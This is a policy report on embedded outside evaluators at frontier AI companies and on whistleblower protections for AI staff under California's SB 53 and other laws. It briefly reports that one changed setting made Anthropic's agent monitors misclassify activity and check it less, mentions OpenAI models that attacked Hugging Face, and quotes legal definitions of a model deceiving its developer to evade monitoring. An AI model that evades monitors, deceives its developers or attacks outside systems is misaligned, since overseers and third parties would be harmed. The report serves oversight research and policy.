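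In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. All frontier companies would have to give them "roughly employee-like access", according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The evaluators could come from the government or from government-licensed private organisations. Another principle would let the government block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. An evaluator's warning could then reach someone outside the company with the power to act on it.

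Anthropic already has such a team. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The table compares them with a typical embedded specialist.

| | Embedded specialist | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay** | A salary from the company, and often shares | No shares in Anthropic and no financial dependence on it |
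| **Access** | Whatever the job requires | Close to an employee's, but without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| **Duty** | Help the team build a safe model | Assess the company's risks, incidents and practices independently |
| **Publication** | Needs the company's permission | Anthropic can't veto publication but can require narrow redactions |

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports the conditions on pay and adds that even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see this team's work. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that METR may also comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have less freedom. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio, in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, needs the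 company's approval to publish.

Early trials suggest that working inside the company helps. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks in March testing the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. METR found that changing one setting made the software misclassify the agents' activity, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. This flaw would have been very hard to find without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

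A later investigation at OpenAI, after its models attacked Hugging Face, was more limited. The evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had six days and could not query the model involved. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. One senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board. The most serious concerns would go to the government if the company's own governance failed. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), adds that evaluators should have prompt, unfiltered contact with boards, protection from retaliation and no payment that depends on their findings. Embedded specialists would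 also benefit from this contact with boards and protection from retaliation.

Companies also object that evaluators may learn trade secrets, discover something that creates legal trouble, and take up engineers' time. Charnock and colleagues suggest restricting what evaluators can take away and making them wait before joining a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners face a similar restriction and must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised. The risk of legal trouble is harder to remove, because an assessment isn't worth much if it can't uncover anything that would embarrass the company.

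Critics outside the companies have focused on three weaknesses. One is the small number of evaluators. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. In the invented company, where 20 teams each make 150 changes a week, reviewing every change would take 750 hours, and six people have only 240. But evaluators can learn a lot from a sample. If 5 per cent of changes skip a required safety check, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Krell's criticism applies more strongly to rare problems and to work that needs long experiments.

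Independence is a more serious problem, because the companies choose their evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, claims that Anthropic and its associates in effect control the outside auditors. It offers little evidence of control, but few organisations can do this work, and many of their staff belong to the same professional circles as the companies' safety researchers. Government licensing would help only if the regulator also assigned evaluators to companies.

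The third weakness is that access can shrink once the details are negotiated. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, from the AI newsletter thezvi, argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully delivered employee-like access, and that audits may have no consequences. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised such access in September, but the agreements OpenAI signed in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire were for short assessments on agreed topics. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, from the same newsletter, notes that the evaluators can't use the company's internal messaging system, can talk only to certain people, and will not check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Such checks were the main purpose of Amodei's proposal.

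An evaluator could still give embedded staff another route for a concern that managers have ignored. Charnock and colleagues expect employees to tell evaluators things in conversation that they would not report through formal channels. At OpenAI, however, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Three safety researchers objected that this arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide problems. OpenAI had recently dismissed them, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside safety collaboration. Even if the dismissals were justified, a champion who knows about them may hesitate to talk to an evaluator.

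## Legal protection for people who raise concerns

A champion with a concern also has to consider whether the company could punish them for raising it. In California, this can depend on how they got the role, because a recent state law gives its strongest protection only to employees whose job includes certain safety responsibilities. A specialist hired to test models for dangerous capabilities clearly has such responsibilities, but a developer who makes similar checks as a favour to the team may not, even if both find the same problem.

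### Whom California's SB 53 covers

The worker protections in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, have been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The law applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large developers, defined as those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

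The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". In the part of the law on employees, a critical safety incident is any of these:

- Someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death, injury or loss of property.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
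- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The definition of a covered employee doesn't mention job titles, minimum hours or written duties. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. It says a court may have to decide.

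The table applies the definition to three people. The entries are readings of the wording, and a court could disagree with them.

| | Full-time embedded specialist | Assigned champion with written duties | Volunteer with unwritten duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work** | Tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon | Must check that the testers received the version due for release | Makes the same check by informal agreement |
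| **Covered?** | Clearly | Probably | Uncertain |
| **The company's best argument against** | The specialist is a contractor, not an employee | Checking version numbers is clerical work, not managing risk | Nobody made the volunteer responsible, and they could stop at any time |
| **The person's best evidence** | The job description | The written duties and the protected time | Messages showing that the team relied on the checks |

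The wording of a champion's duties matters as much as their existence. A duty to "promote responsible AI" would be much weaker evidence that the champion is legally protected than a duty to check the tests for biological weapons risk. An embedded specialist who works only on bias in a model's answers might not be protected either.

The company could remove most of the doubt about a volunteer's status, without making them an assigned member, by confirming in writing that they are responsible for particular safety checks for as long as they hold the role. Champions can also find out where they stand before a dispute, because SB 53 requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by sending each of them a notice every year. If the company sends notices and a champion doesn't get one, the champion should ask why.

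### Which concerns the law protects

SB 53 protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act's transparency rules, or that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The transparency rules require large developers, among other things, to follow their own published safety frameworks.

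A catastrophic risk has to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It also has to arise from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a cyberattack doesn't count if a person directs the model to carry it out, however large the attack.

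To be protected, the employee must also raise the concern with the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, anyone with authority over the employee, or any other covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. A champion who writes to both the development lead and a central safety specialist would normally meet this condition.

In the earlier example, testers ran the biological-weapons test on version 12 of the model, but the company plans to release version 14. The champion's legal protection depends heavily on the company's own framework. If the framework requires a new test after every round of training, the company has already violated it, and the champion doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous. If it requires only a test of the release version, the company won't violate it until the release on Monday. SB 53 refers to a developer that "has violated"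 the rules, so a court would have to decide whether the law protects a warning made the Tuesday before.

If the company says in its framework only that it "may consider" a new test, the champion has to rely on the danger itself for protection, which is hard when the complaint is that nobody has tested for it. The vague commitments that Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks therefore weaken employees' legal protection too.

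### What California's general law adds

California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers every employee of a frontier developer, whatever their duties. It protects those who report something they reasonably believe is illegal, whether to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. According to a law-firm guide, *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, it also protects those who refuse to do something illegal.

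SB 53 made this older whistleblower law more useful by setting new rules for developers. Any employee can now report that a large developer misled the public about its safety framework, failed to follow it, or didn't tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days.

The volunteer's position is therefore uncertain mainly when a model seems dangerous but nobody appears to have broken a rule. Such cases may be common because the field has so few settled rules. Contractors generally fall outside both laws, even though companies often use them to test models.

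### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large developers must give covered employees a reasonable way to report these dangers and breaches anonymously inside the company. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report.

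Anonymous reports may not stay anonymous. In the invented company with 20 champions, a report about one team's rewards would make that team's champion the obvious author, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid a company to look for the author. The Institute also found that employees can use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a problem, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause. Someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them.

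The rules of proof favour employees. Suppose a company dismisses a specialist three weeks after they report a danger to the Attorney General. The specialist has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

A court can issue a temporary order against the company before deciding the case, and the order stays in force during an appeal. The court must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other covered employees from speaking up. Employees can also seek damages and their lawyers' fees, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains.

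California's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, an amount that a company with $500 million in annual revenue receives in under 11 minutes. SB 53's better-known penalty of up to $1 million applies to breaches of its transparency rules, not to retaliation. The main deterrent is therefore the threat of a lawsuit, which depends on an employee being willing to sue.

### New York, the EU and Britain

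New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It mainly requires large developers to publish their safety measures and promptly report incidents, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. The act appears to give employees no new protection. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares employee protections in the state laws and cites those in California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, but none in the RAISE Act.

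New York employees may still be better protected than Californians, because their state's general whistleblower law is broader. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the law protects contractors as well as employees, and it covers reports of dangers to public health or safety even when no law has been broken and only one person is at risk. All three people in the table could use it without having to argue about their job responsibilities. New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, has also invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential website.

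Since August 2026, Article 87 of the EU AI Act has applied the EU Whistleblower Directive to anyone who reports a breach of the act. The directive protects people who learned of the breach through their work, whether or not safety was part of their job, so the specialist, the champion and the volunteer have the same protection. It also covers contractors, former staff and relatives who could suffer retaliation.

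The directive fills two other gaps in SB 53. It covers breaches that are very likely to happen, which would help a champion who warns of a problem before a release. It also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger, whereas SB 53 does not protect public disclosure. However, the report must concern a breach of the AI Act or conduct that defeats the Act's purpose, and ignoring the voluntary Code of Practice does not automatically count as either. Each EU country applies the directive through its own law, so someone employed in San Francisco may be unable to rely on it.

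Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, is considering changes to its whistleblowing law. Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026) reports that the government is asking whether the kinds of wrongdoing people can report under existing law are broad enough to include new risks from AI.

### Proposals in the US Congress

The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that federal law generally protects private-sector staff only when they report specific kinds of wrongdoing, which most AI safety warnings don't involve.

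The strongest proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. All three people in the table would qualify. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026), a worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive double their lost pay.

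In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley then tried to get the original bill through the Senate by unanimous consent in late September. The bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

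The House of Representatives has considered weaker protection. The Great American AI Act, a draft published in June, would have banned retaliation against employees who report breaches of federal AI law, but didn't require an anonymous channel. Its sponsors later split it up and put the rules for frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. That bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, July 2026) lists no protection for employees.

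The July version would also have stopped states from imposing their own rules on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reporting. This could have weakened SB 53's protections indirectly, because employees can't report breaches of rules that no longer apply. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan released a new outline in November that would leave stronger state laws in force. The full text was not yet public at the end of that month.

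### Confidentiality agreements

Staff may also keep quiet because they have signed a confidentiality agreement, which bars them from sharing the company's information, or a non-disparagement agreement, which bars them from criticising the company. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement when he left, putting nearly $2 million in vested shares at risk. Sayidali and colleagues credit press coverage, not the law, with making OpenAI back down.

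That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They added that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

SB 53 now bars contracts that prevent covered employees from making the disclosures it protects. California's general whistleblower law also bars company rules that stop any employee from reporting illegal conduct to a government agency or a manager, as CalChamber's *Whistleblower Protections* explains. A company can still forbid staff to give confidential information to journalists.

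SB 53's list of recipients for protected disclosures does not include outside evaluators, such as METR's team at Anthropic, so a champion who tells them something confidential may have no protection under the law. A company that wants staff to speak freely to evaluators could solve this by giving everyone written permission in advance.

### Cases at AI companies

Public evidence of retaliation comes mainly from individual cases with disputed facts. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her concerns played no part. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the difficulty of proving retaliation in such a case is itself a warning to the staff who remain. Even if the company's account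 is correct, those staff can't easily verify it.

SB 53 might not have helped her, because child safety doesn't fit the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. She would probably have needed to show that she had reported a breach of some law. The same question would arise for the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed later in the year.

Companies can also ignore staff without punishing them. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing so that releases would stay on schedule.

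These cases can't show how common retaliation is, or how many people stay silent for fear of it. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an anonymised annual report on the disclosures received from covered employees. A low number of disclosures could mean that staff had few concerns or were afraid to report them. Anonymous surveys with separate questions about fear, like Boeing's, would help to distinguish the two.

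### What the law can't reach

Retaliation laws work best against visible acts such as dismissal. Refusing someone a promotion can also be retaliation, but it is much harder to prove. Suppose 100 engineers raise concerns, and 50 of them would normally be promoted that year. If annoyed managers promote only 30, then 70 miss out, including 20 who would have been promoted had they kept quiet. Each of the 70 may suspect retaliation, but their individual records probably won't show who the 20 are.

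Leaving someone out of meetings is even harder to challenge, since their pay and title stay the same and the team can call it an oversight. A champion who no longer hears about plans can't object to them, so being left out may do more damage to safety than a missed promotion. The company could look for both problems by comparing the promotions and meeting invitations of people who have raised concerns with those of similar colleagues who haven't.

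These protections also do not require a company to agree with a concern. It can send the champion the monthly updates and still release the model. The Institute for Law & AI notes that even California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law.
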